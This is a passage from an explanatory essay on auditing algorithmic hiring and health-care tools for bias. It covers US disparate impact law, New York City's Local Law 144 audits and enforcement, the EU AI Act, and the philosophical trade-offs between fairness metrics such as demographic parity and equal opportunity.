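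An employer that tries to remove a disparate impact can end up committing disparate treatment. The quickest way to get another 80 people from group B through the hiring screen is to lower the cut-off score for that group alone. But the 1991 amendments also forbid employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. So the group-specific cut-offs on Wilms and Heitz's Pareto frontier may be the best compromise mathematically available and still be illegal in American hiring.

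*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) is the best-known example of this conflict. The city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates and the city feared a disparate impact claim. The firefighters who had passed sued for disparate treatment and won. The Supreme Court held that before an employer takes such a step, it needs a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. According to a commentary on Spill, the Court left open whether the city had also violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee. Justice Scalia predicted that the "war between disparate impact and equal protection" would come sooner or later.

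Employers can more safely change the screen for all applicants. If years of uninterrupted work add little to the prediction but lower group B's scores, the vendor can drop that feature. The employer still has to know applicants' groups to find out which features to remove, and lawyers disagree about how far an employer may go in choosing a model because of its effect on one race. An auditor who recommends a repair in the United States should therefore say whether the repair applies one rule to all applicants.

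### The federal retreat since 2025

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch from within the Justice Department, concluded that the EEOC's reading of Title VII's disparate impact provisions, including the Uniform Guidelines, is unconstitutional. The EEOC's chair had requested the opinion. The office argued that the guidelines threaten liability for unequal effects alone and so "pressure employers to engage in race-based decisionmaking" (quoted in Mealey's *Justice Department Says EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Are ‘Unconstitutional’*, 2026).

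The separate cut-off shows why this worry is reasonable. An employer that fears a lawsuit whenever its ratio drops below 0.8 has a reason to manage its numbers by race. The weak point is the word "alone", because Title VII lets an employer justify an unequal effect. An employer with a well-validated test has a defence that doesn't require counting anyone by race, although proving it costs money and many employers would prefer to avoid a lawsuit.

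The opinion changes less than its language suggests. It binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in the law, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims, as can people suing under state law, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). On June 30 the EEOC rescinded two documents. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) describes them as nearly 40 years old, which doesn't fit the 1978 Guidelines.

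A federal investigation is therefore much less likely than it was in 2024, but an American employer still has legal reasons to know its impact ratios. New York's requirement would remain even if the federal Guidelines ended, because the city copied the calculation into its own rules.

### What Local Law 144 prescribes

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, forbids employers to use an "automated employment decision tool" unless it has had a bias audit by an independent auditor within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and wrote the detailed rules.

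The law covers jobs based at least part of the time in a New York office, remote jobs attached to such an office, and employment agencies in the city. The duty falls on the employer or agency, not the vendor. In *Code & conduct*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Groves (2024) found that early drafts had put the duty on vendors and developers.

Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. An employer that gives the hiring screen's score and a recruiter's rating equal weight seems to need no audit. The law also exempts software that searches a bank of résumés for people to invite to apply, because those people have not yet applied.

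For a tool that selects people, the auditor must calculate each group's selection rate and its impact ratio, which is that rate divided by the most selected group's. The auditor makes this comparison three times: between men and women, between seven racial and ethnic categories, and between the 14 combinations of the two. The categories are those that employers already use in reports to the EEOC. A complete audit therefore contains 23 impact ratios. The rule includes a worked example of a résumé screen, and these are some of its combined categories:

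| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Hispanic women | 190 | 82 | 43.2% | 0.827 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

In the example, the ratio for women is 0.979 and the lowest ratio for any race is 0.84. The only ratio below 0.8 appears when the auditor combines sex and race, but it is based on just 17 people. If the screen had selected one more of them, the ratio would have been 0.90.

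The rule lets the auditor leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the example, 2% is about 51 people, so the auditor could omit the ratio of 0.789 and publish a table with no ratio below 0.8. The summary must still give the omitted group's size, its selection rate and the reason for the omission, so a reader could calculate the ratio. The exemption prevents auditors from drawing conclusions from very few people, but the smallest groups may never have a published ratio.

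The auditor must report how many applicants didn't state their race or sex and leave those applicants out of the calculations. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an official FAQ, forbids auditors from inferring a person's group, for example from their name.

### Tools that produce a score

Many hiring tools rank or score applicants and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these tools, the rule replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The auditor then divides each group's scoring rate by the highest scoring rate of any group.

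This measures the gap at the median, where few employers would set their cut-off. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for 200 interviews, and half of each group scores above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0, which indicates no disparity. But if 160 of the 200 highest scorers are from one group and 40 from the other, the employer interviews 16% of the first group and 4% of the second, a ratio of 0.25. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors measure disparities across the whole range of scores and at the cut-offs that employers use.

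### No pass mark, and no other definition

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and DCWP says the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". In DCWP's second worked example, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Ten of the 14 combined categories have ratios below 0.8, and the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. An employer could publish that table and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144. The employer might still be violating other laws against discrimination, which the city's Commission on Human Rights enforces at the local level.

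The law therefore requires an auditor to measure only departures from demographic parity. An audit of the hiring screen would report the ratio of 0.64. It would omit the difference in precision and the equal true positive rates, which are the vendor's best defence. An employer that picked applicants by lottery would get a ratio close to 1.

A comment in New York City's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* made this objection before the rule became final. It argued that the rule "equates bias with score or categorization differences by group" and ignores validity, meaning whether the scores measure what they are supposed to. It cited the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the American testing profession's code, which treats fairness as a complex concept.

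The objection is right about what the ratio leaves out, but the city had a practical reason to choose a simple measure. Employers seldom have the data on rejected applicants that a test of error rates would need. The fixed formula also gave auditors a common test, which many had complained of lacking, and Groves counts this among the law's few successes.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent about 18 months looking for bias audits on the websites of employers, vendors and auditors, because the city keeps no register. Their 2025 study covers all the audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software, according to an industry report.

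That contrast doesn't prove that employers are breaking the law, because some tracking software only files applications and some companies may not hire in New York. An earlier search by Wright and colleagues, which Gerchick and colleagues summarise, found only 13 audit reports. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool falls under the law, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this uncertainty.

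Wright and colleagues found that 96% of impact ratios were above 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. Most of this apparent disagreement could arise because the first figure counts ratios and the second counts audits. If each of an audit's 23 ratios had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the others, about 60% of audits would contain at least one such ratio. A reader who sees a single low ratio in an otherwise good table should therefore check how many people it represents before concluding much from it.

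All the low ratios in the larger study involved race or a combination of race and sex, and none came from comparing men with women overall. Gerchick and colleagues looked at each set of comparisons separately and found a ratio below 0.8 in 23% of them. In 41% of those sets, the tool favoured white applicants over a non-white group by more than the four-fifths rule allows. The others showed no clear pattern.

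Missing data could change many of these results. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several audits they outnumbered those who had. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the most extreme selection rates that a group could have if everyone in the unknown category belonged to it:

selected / (applicants + unknown) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) / (applicants + unknown)

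These limits can be wide. In the city's first worked example, the screen selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, and the reported impact ratio is 0.84. The example also includes 250 people of unknown race or sex. If all 250 were Black and the screen rejected every one, the selection rate would be 170 / 640, or 27%, and the impact ratio would be 0.51. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27.

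Across the published audits, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under this worst case. Gerchick and colleagues recognise that the missing applicants are unlikely to come from a single group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. The second figure is more realistic, though people who decline to state their race may differ from those who do. Auditors can calculate the limits from numbers the law already requires, so they have little excuse for leaving them out.

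The source of the data was often a bigger problem than the calculations. Local Law 144 lets several employers pool their records from using the same tool, even if they hire for different kinds of job. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed data or has never used the tool before. Readers usually couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted reports on HireVue's tools, and these reports appeared to include results from the same analyses.

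Auditors may use "test data" if there are too few real records, and 16% of the reports did. DCWP requires only an explanation of where this data came from. In one case the auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, and in another the test data gave every group the same selection rate, so neither result can be used to judge how the tool treats applicants.

Prescribing a metric removed the argument over definitions, but auditors still calculated it differently. An impact ratio can't exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rule requires, yet 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1. Auditors had differed over which groups to consider when they looked for the highest rate.

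### How the city has enforced the law

Under New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer that uses a tool without a valid audit faces a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so using one tool for 30 days without an audit could cost up to $44,000. That would hurt a small firm but not a large one. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published their study.

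DCWP's commissioner told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025) that the agency had no special expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for that lack. She also reported that few people had complained.

The number of complaints was poor evidence of compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff had made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that in one call the operator told the caller to complain to the employer. Applicants would also have trouble knowing what to complain about,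 since they see only their own rejection.

DCWP checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way employers posted the results. All 32 companies had published an audit, so neither count includes employers that should have published one and didn't.

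The agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and check whether employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the Comptroller had found. (Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, sells these bias audits and produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' sample, so it gains if employers expect stricter enforcement.)

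The agency has since become more aggressive. *Don't Try This in New York City*, a November 2026 warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money, more staff and a new data analysis division. It lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. This is evidence of the agency's intentions, but a record of fines under Local Law 144 would be better evidence that employers have reason to comply.

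Groves interviewed auditors and other experts in 2023 and early 2024 and concluded that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create an auditing system that made hiring fairer. One reason is that the law relied on publicity. Employers had to publish a bad result but did not have to fix its cause, and only about 20 had published anything by then. Auditors also struggled to get the data they needed. Some said, however, that the law had pushed companies to make wider changes in how they managed AI, which a count of published audits would not show. One interviewee saw the law as a flawed first attempt that would help later ones improve.

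### Laws that leave the metric open

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes software for recruiting and selecting workers as high-risk. Article 10 requires the provider of such a system to examine its training, validation and testing data for biases likely to harm people's fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The Act doesn't say how to measure a bias. Article 13 comes closest to specifying a measurement, by requiring the instructions for use to describe, where appropriate, how the system performs for specific groups of people.

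Two vendors could therefore examine the same hiring screen, one comparing selection rates and the other comparing true positive rates, and reach opposite conclusions while both following Article 10. EU discrimination law doesn't settle the matter either, because it has no fixed equivalent of the four-fifths rule. For hiring tools, the Act lets the provider assess its own compliance, so it requires no outside auditor. Article 10 is more permissive about data than New York's law, allowing providers to process sensitive information such as ethnic origin, under strict conditions, when they can't detect and correct bias in any other way.

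The Act originally scheduled most duties for high-risk systems to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. An auditor working to the original date should check the amended timetable before telling a client which duties are already binding.

Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI required developers and users of such systems to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Companies using a system to make important decisions about people would have to assess its impact every year and describe the metrics they used, but they could choose those metrics themselves. The legislature later moved the starting date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, to give itself another session to amend the law, so the 2024 text may not reflect an employer's current duties.

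California regulations that took effect in October 2025 apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated systems. They make bias testing, or its absence, relevant evidence if an applicant sues, though they don't require employers to test. A court can consider how good and how recent the testing was, what it found, and what the employer did about it. An employer that measured only impact ratios would have to explain why that was enough. This is a stronger reason to choose a metric carefully than anything in Local Law 144. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes the rules facing employers in the state as increasingly complex.

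Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 1, 2026, and requires employers to give notice when they use AI for these decisions (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

| Rule | Metric | Threshold | Who tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Uniform Guidelines | Ratio of selection rates | 0.8, as a rule of thumb | Employer |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Impact ratio by sex, race or ethnicity, and both combined | None | Independent auditor, every year |
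| EU AI Act (hiring tools) | None named | None | Provider |
| Colorado, 2024 text | Company's choice | None | Company using the system |
| California, 2025 regulations | None named | None | Employer, if it chooses to |

### Technical standards

When a law doesn't specify a metric, the main published technical documents on bias don't prescribe one either. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC issued a technical report on bias in AI systems, TR 24027, in 2021. It explains several of the fairness definitions discussed here, including demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, but as a technical report it contains no requirements. An auditor can cite it to explain what a definition means, but not to justify choosing one over another.

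The engineering association IEEE published a standard on algorithmic bias, IEEE 7003, in early 2025. It sets out a process in which an organisation identifies the people a system affects, considers the risks of bias, and records its decisions in a "bias profile". Two organisations could follow the standard and choose different metrics.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a standard on managing bias to support the AI Act. This one could have more legal weight, because a provider that follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. If a cited standard named a metric, it would influence most European audits without any change in the law. The drafters would have to find one definition of fairness that suits hiring, credit and exam marking, which differ in whether anyone ever learns the true outcome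 and in which mistakes do the most harm.

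## Choosing a definition and defending the choice

When the law doesn't specify a metric, an auditor can narrow the options by asking whether the target variable measures what matters, whether past discrimination has distorted the recorded outcomes, who is harmed by each kind of mistake, and whether the benefit is scarce. The answers rarely leave only one definition, so the auditor also needs a moral view of what the decision-maker owes the people it judges, and should state that view openly.

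### Does the target variable measure what matters?

American health systems use commercial software to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product using the records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. The software was trained to predict each patient's health-care costs in the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% for this help.

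At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The software did not use race, and it predicted costs well. But it underestimated how ill Black patients were, because they cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the cost difference to barriers such as transport and work, lower trust in the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients.

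Two common fairness tests, calibration and demographic parity, would have missed the problem. The scores were well calibrated for cost. Among the top 5%, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. Black patients made up about 12% of the records but 17.7% of those above the cut-off, so the software selected them at roughly 1.6 times the rate of white patients. An auditor testing for demographic parity with the four-fifths rule would have wrongly concluded that white patients were at a disadvantage.

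To estimate the harm, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, present the 46.5% as the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but the simulation relied on knowing how ill each patient turned out to be. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models, the Black share of the top 3% was 14.1% for a model that predicted cost and 26.7% for one that predicted chronic conditions. Changing what the model predicted had a large effect, nearly doubling the Black share, but the result was still well below the simulated 46.5%.

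Predicting chronic conditions instead of costs also reduced accuracy only a little. The patients the cost model ranked highest accounted for 16.5% of all costs, against 12.1% for those the chronic-conditions model ranked highest. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. A new target that combined health with cost then reduced by 84% the excess illness among Black patients compared with White patients who had the same score.

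If the target is wrong, the auditor should ask for a new one before comparing definitions. Equal error rates in predicting cost would not have helped a sick patient who had trouble getting to a doctor. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes the question of whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. To answer it, the auditor needs at least one other measure to compare with the target, but may not need much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a tool that compares possible targets by race, and reports a test of it on the health-cost problem with 1,024 records, 3% of those available.

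In hiring, the auditor has to find out what "suitable" means in the employer's files. It could mean a good rating from a supervisor, high sales, or staying for a year. If it means staying for a year, a capable employee who left after ten months because of a hostile manager counts as unsuitable.

### Has discrimination distorted the record?

An employer can choose a sensible target and still record it badly. Suppose "suitable" means "does the job well", but supervisors underrate some people in group B. The files show 200 suitable applicants in that group, but the true number is 300. Because the screen learned from the supervisors' ratings, it selects 20% of the 100 underrated people, the same rate as for everyone else with a poor rating.

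- **According to the files,** the screen selects 160 of group B's 200 suitable applicants, or 80%, the same as in group A.
- **In reality,** it selects 180 of 300, or 60%.

The screen passes equal opportunity only because the test uses the same biased ratings that skewed the screen. Equalized odds, predictive parity, equal accuracy and calibration have the same weakness, since they all compare decisions or scores with recorded outcomes. Demographic parity does not use recorded outcomes, so an auditor who distrusts the record has a reason to prefer it.

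Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this problem "label bias" and concede that it has no easy solution. Arrest records, for example, reflect policing as well as crime, so developers often predict only arrests for violent offences, which researchers believe are less prone to this bias.

An auditor needs evidence from outside the distorted file to measure the distortion. For example, an employer could ask people who don't know which group each worker belongs to to grade samples of the work, and then compare those grades with the supervisors' ratings.

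A record can also be accurate and still reflect injustice. If group B's schools were poor, its applicants may be less prepared for the job, and marking them more carefully won't change that. Whether the employer should make up for the poor schooling is a moral question.

### What each definition assumes about justice

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian describe the underlying disagreement in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016). They separate the quality a decision-maker cares about, such as ability, from the record meant to measure it. People with the worldview "what you see is what you get" assume the record reflects the quality accurately. People with the worldview "we're all equal" believe the groups do not differ in the quality, so a difference in the record must come from bad measurement or earlier disadvantage.

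Someone with the first worldview accepts that half of group A and a fifth of group B are suitable, and is satisfied because the screen selects 80% of the suitable people in each group. Someone with the second thinks that group B has as large a share of suitable people as group A, and sees the gap between selection rates of 50% and 32% as a sign that the screen overlooks suitable people in group B. Evidence can sometimes show that both are wrong. In the last example, with the underrated workers, the true share in group B was 30%, not 20% or 50%.

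Evidence won't always settle the argument, because "we're all equal" can also be a moral commitment. A person may accept that group B is less prepared today and still think it wrong to hold that against its members. Political philosophers have several theories about when doing so is wrong, and the theories favour different definitions of fairness.

The least demanding conception of equality of opportunity is the formal one, under which everyone may compete and the employer judges them only by their present qualifications. This supports individual fairness, or a single cut-off for everyone. John Rawls thought that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should also have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into. On this view, measuring fairness only among suitable applicants starts too late, because schooling has already affected who is suitable. That is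 an argument for demographic parity, or for offering applicants training. But Rawls was writing about a society's main institutions, and holding one employer responsible for repairing them requires a further argument.

Luck egalitarians object to disadvantages that come from circumstances people did not choose, but accept those that come from their choices. Their view fits conditional demographic parity if the legitimate factors are things applicants could control. But it is hard to separate choice from circumstance. The applicant who spent three years looking after a child may have chosen to stay at home, but perhaps only because she couldn't afford childcare.

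Other philosophers doubt that equality matters in itself. If a screen selects 80% of group A's suitable applicants and 60% of group B's, the vendor could equalise the rates by rejecting another 100 suitable people from group A. The screen would then satisfy equal opportunity, and nobody would be better off. Derek Parfit called this the levelling-down objection. Prioritarians, who think that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, would check whether group B's rate had risen from 60%. Sufficientarians, who care that everyone has enough, might set a minimum true positive rate for every group. An auditor can meet both concerns by checking each group's rate as well as the gap between groups.

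### Who pays for each mistake?

A hiring screen can reject a suitable applicant, which harms the applicant, or pass an unsuitable one, which mainly harms the employer by wasting a recruiter's time. An auditor concerned with applicants therefore has good reason to compare true positive rates across groups, as equal opportunity requires. In criminal justice, being "selected" can mean going to jail, so a defendant has most to fear from a false positive, which favours comparing false positive rates.

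The costs also determine where a decision-maker should set the cut-off. Corbett-Davies and Goel work this out for detention before trial, and the same reasoning applies to hiring. Let p be an applicant's chance of being suitable, b the value of finding a suitable person, and c the cost of an interview. The employer pays c whatever happens and gains b only if the applicant is suitable, so the expected gain is p × b − c. Interviewing is worthwhile when:

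p ≥ c / b

If finding a suitable person is worth four interviews, an employer should interview anyone with at least a 25% chance of being suitable. If preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining someone does harm, a judge should detain anyone with at least a 50% chance of committing one.

An employer's calculation usually leaves out what the job is worth to the applicant. If the applicant's benefit equals the employer's, including it doubles b and lowers the cut-off to 12.5%. So an auditor should ask whose gains and losses were counted in setting a cut-off. Ragnedda and Ruiu would extend the question to burdens that fairness metrics seldom include, such as the time applicants, patients or welfare recipients spend on paperwork and appeals when an organisation automates its decisions to save money.

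### Is the benefit scarce?

A licensing office that wrongly refuses someone a driving licence can correct the mistake without taking a licence from anyone else. An employer with 50 interview slots can't, because giving a slot to one applicant means refusing it to another. So changes that improve group B's chances reduce group A's, unless the screen becomes more accurate.

When a benefit is scarce, the order in which the system ranks people is especially important. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that programmes like the one in the health-care study have limited places, so a score is meant to find the patients who would benefit most. The auditor can compare the last people selected from one group with the first people rejected from the other. If those rejected were sicker, the ranking is wrong whatever the overall rates are. The patient swaps in the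 health-care simulation were this kind of comparison.

Scarcity can also justify using different cut-offs for different groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel generally favour one standard for everyone, but they accept that a lender that cannot fund every qualified borrower might reasonably give priority to some groups. US employers have much less freedom, because federal law forbids them to use different cut-offs by race or sex.

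### The objection that one standard produces unequal error rates

Corbett-Davies and Goel reject both equal opportunity and equalized odds as tests of discrimination. They argue that error rates usually differ between groups even if a decision-maker estimates everyone's chances correctly and applies the same cut-off to all. Suppose a different hiring tool sorts applicants by their chance of being suitable:

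| Chance of being suitable | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 400 | 100 |
| 40% | 400 | 100 |
| 10% | 200 | 800 |

As in the original example, 500 people in group A and 200 in group B are suitable. The employer interviews everyone whose chance of being suitable is above 50%, so it interviews 320 of the 500 suitable people in group A (64%) and 80 of the 200 in group B (40%). The tool badly fails equal opportunity, although the employer treated people with the same chance alike.

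To raise group B's rate to 64%, the employer would have to interview all 100 group B applicants with a 40% chance and another 80 with a 10% chance, while turning away 400 group A applicants with a 40% chance. Those 400 could reasonably call this unfair.

This happens because an error rate averages over everyone in a group, including people far from the cut-off, while a double standard would show up at the cut-off. Researchers call this problem infra-marginality. It also affects a common test for bias based on precision, which compares how often decisions about each group turn out to be right, for example how often loans to each group are repaid. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, built an alternative test that estimates the cut-off applied to each group. They studied 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina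 and found that the common test can mislead in practice.

Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible, using group membership if it helps, and then applying one cut-off, instead of equalizing error rates. In their example of COMPAS in Broward County, women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, so a judge who treated equal scores alike would have been too harsh on women. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women for this reason.

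This is a strong argument against treating every gap in error rates as discrimination, but a weaker one for ignoring the gaps, because a person's "chance of being suitable" depends on the information the tool has about them. In the table, 80 of group B's 200 suitable people are among those with a 10% chance. Perhaps nobody could have identified them, or perhaps the vendor never collected the information needed to do so, such as experience in jobs that people in group B more often hold. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves point out that a bank that judged applicants only by their neighbourhood could have perfectly calibrated scores and still refuse loans to creditworthy people in poor areas.

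An auditor who finds unequal true positive rates should therefore look for the cause. One way is to give a sample of applicants a work test and add the results to the model. If group B's rate rises towards group A's, the screen was missing relevant information and the vendor can improve it. If the rate doesn't change, the gap is more likely to reflect a real difference between the groups in how well applicants' records show their abilities.

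### Decision trees for choosing a metric

Several groups have turned such questions into flowcharts. A well-known one comes with Aequitas, an open-source auditing toolkit first developed at the University of Chicago. The user first chooses between equal representation and equal errors. Choosing representation leads to demographic parity or to equal numbers from each group. A user who chooses errors then states whether the system punishes people or helps them. If it punishes them, the flowchart leads to measures based on false positives, and if it helps them, to measures based on the people it wrongly leaves out.

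The later branches are useful because they would stop an auditor from checking only false positives in a programme that helps people, and they record the reasons for a choice in a form that others can dispute. But the hardest decision comes at the first branch, where the flowchart helps least. Two auditors could use it on the same data from the hiring screen and reach opposite verdicts. The screen fails if the auditor chooses representation, because the selection rates are 50% and 32%, but passes if the auditor chooses errors and then help, because the true positive rate is 80% in both groups.

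A flowchart's result also depends on whether its user has the facts right. An auditor of the health-care software might have answered "yes" to a question about whether the recorded outcomes were reliable, because the hospital's bills were correct. A flowchart is a reasonable way to document a choice, but someone still has to investigate the target and argue for the moral premise.

### Who chooses in practice

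In many companies nobody makes a deliberate choice. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and de Souza Santos, 2025) reports how 26 people who build or manage AI systems, and who had worked in 23 countries between them, said they handle fairness. A few used recognised measures such as equalized odds or calibration. Others relied on overall accuracy or similar performance measures, and some measured nothing. One said a model for COVID-19 data was fair if its accuracy was above 80%.

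Developers, managers, testers and clients all helped interpret what fairness required, but many of the 26 participants said their organisations kept no written record of the result. One said everything happened in internal meetings. When fairness competed with performance or a deadline, most left it out of the decision. "Fairness is the last priority," one said, although two others said it came first and they would extend a deadline for it.

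These interviews are better evidence about builders than about auditors. Boufaied and colleagues recruited participants through LinkedIn and their own contacts, and several participants worked in fields such as remote sensing, where unfair treatment of people is a less obvious concern. Still, an auditor who asks such a team why it chose its metric may find that the team had no reason.

Larger companies have had similar trouble. In *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022) worked with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. The teams found it hard to choose performance metrics and to decide which groups to compare, and they put customers ahead of marginalised groups because of business priorities. In the Schiff interviews, too, the client usually decided how to trade fairness against performance. The party with the most to gain from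 a lenient definition therefore often makes the choice.

### What happens when researchers ask the public

If experts have no special authority on moral questions, it seems natural to ask the people a system affects. In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024) did this with 18 people with no background in AI. Each explored a credit-rating model with an interactive tool that explained eight fairness metrics, then ranked their three favourites.

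Seven participants ranked conditional demographic parity first, six chose counterfactual fairness, and five chose consistency, a form of individual fairness. Two of them ranked counterfactual fairness and consistency equal first. Equal opportunity and equalized odds got one first place each. Nobody ranked demographic parity first, although Luo and colleagues describe it as the most widely used metric in fairness research and New York prescribes it. The participants' answers on how large a gap to allow between groups ranged from 0% to 30%.

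The researchers then divided them into three teams and asked each to agree on a choice. One team voted and split evenly between its last two options. Another insisted on unanimity and reached a deadlock. The third held a debate in which a few people did most of the talking. All three eventually combined conditional demographic parity with counterfactual fairness, and one added consistency. Two teams wanted to start with the group measure and one with the individual measure.

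The teams were instructed to reach a joint decision, and doing so did not resolve their disagreements. None of them settled what a lender should do if a model passed one measure and failed the other. The popularity of conditional demographic parity also shifts the dispute to which factors are legitimate. One participant pointed out that credit history and employment depend partly on age, so comparing only people with similar histories could hide age discrimination. Everyone in the study took the part of a loan applicant, and including lenders or regulators would probably have made agreement harder.

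The teams produced one idea that an auditor could use. A member of the first team suggested applying the group measure to everyone and reserving the individual measure for re-examining a particular person's case after a complaint.

A larger study seems at first to show much more agreement. In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked 110 people to judge public-sector AI systems from a set of 13 that included housing allocation and immigration fraud detection. Ninety per cent agreed that AI should consider people's needs and well-being, and 79% that it should take people's backgrounds into account to address past inequalities. Only 16% thought that AI should rely on objective data alone.

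But 49.5% also agreed that algorithms should pursue only their main goals, without considering human needs, so at least 39% of the participants must have agreed with both that statement and its near opposite. People readily endorse broad statements about fairness, and an auditor can learn little from such answers about which metric they would choose when two conflict. Jackson and colleagues did not ask participants to choose a metric. The participants also worked alone, after a video about AI bias and a worked example featuring a compassionate social worker, which the researchers acknowledge may have steered them towards concerns about equity.

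So far, the evidence suggests that participation reveals disagreement more than it settles it. Participation is still useful because a loan applicant who knows little about equalized odds may be able to explain the harm a wrongful refusal does and whether a gap in employment is relevant to reliability. Auditors will probably learn more by asking people about harms and which factors are legitimate to consider than by asking them to vote on formulas. They should also ask early because, as Ragnedda and Ruiu rightly argue, people consulted only after launch have no say in the system's purpose.

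### A defended choice for the hiring screen

Suppose the screen decides which applicants for an office job go forward to a recruiter. The auditor persuades the employer to give a random sample of applicants from each group a work test before anyone knows the screen's decisions. The people marking the test do not know which group each applicant belongs to. The results match the original tables. Half of group A and a fifth of group B can do the job well, and the screen selects 80% of the suitable people in each group.

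On these facts, equal opportunity is the best main test, and the screen passes it. The work test measures the ability the employer needs, without relying on supervisors' opinions. Wrongful rejection is the mistake that hurts applicants most, and equal opportunity compares how often it happens to suitable people in each group. Predictive parity would instead protect the recruiter, who will find that only half of the applicants selected from group B are suitable. That is a real problem, but the recruiter can identify unsuitable applicants at interview, while applicants whom the screen wrongly rejects never get an interview.

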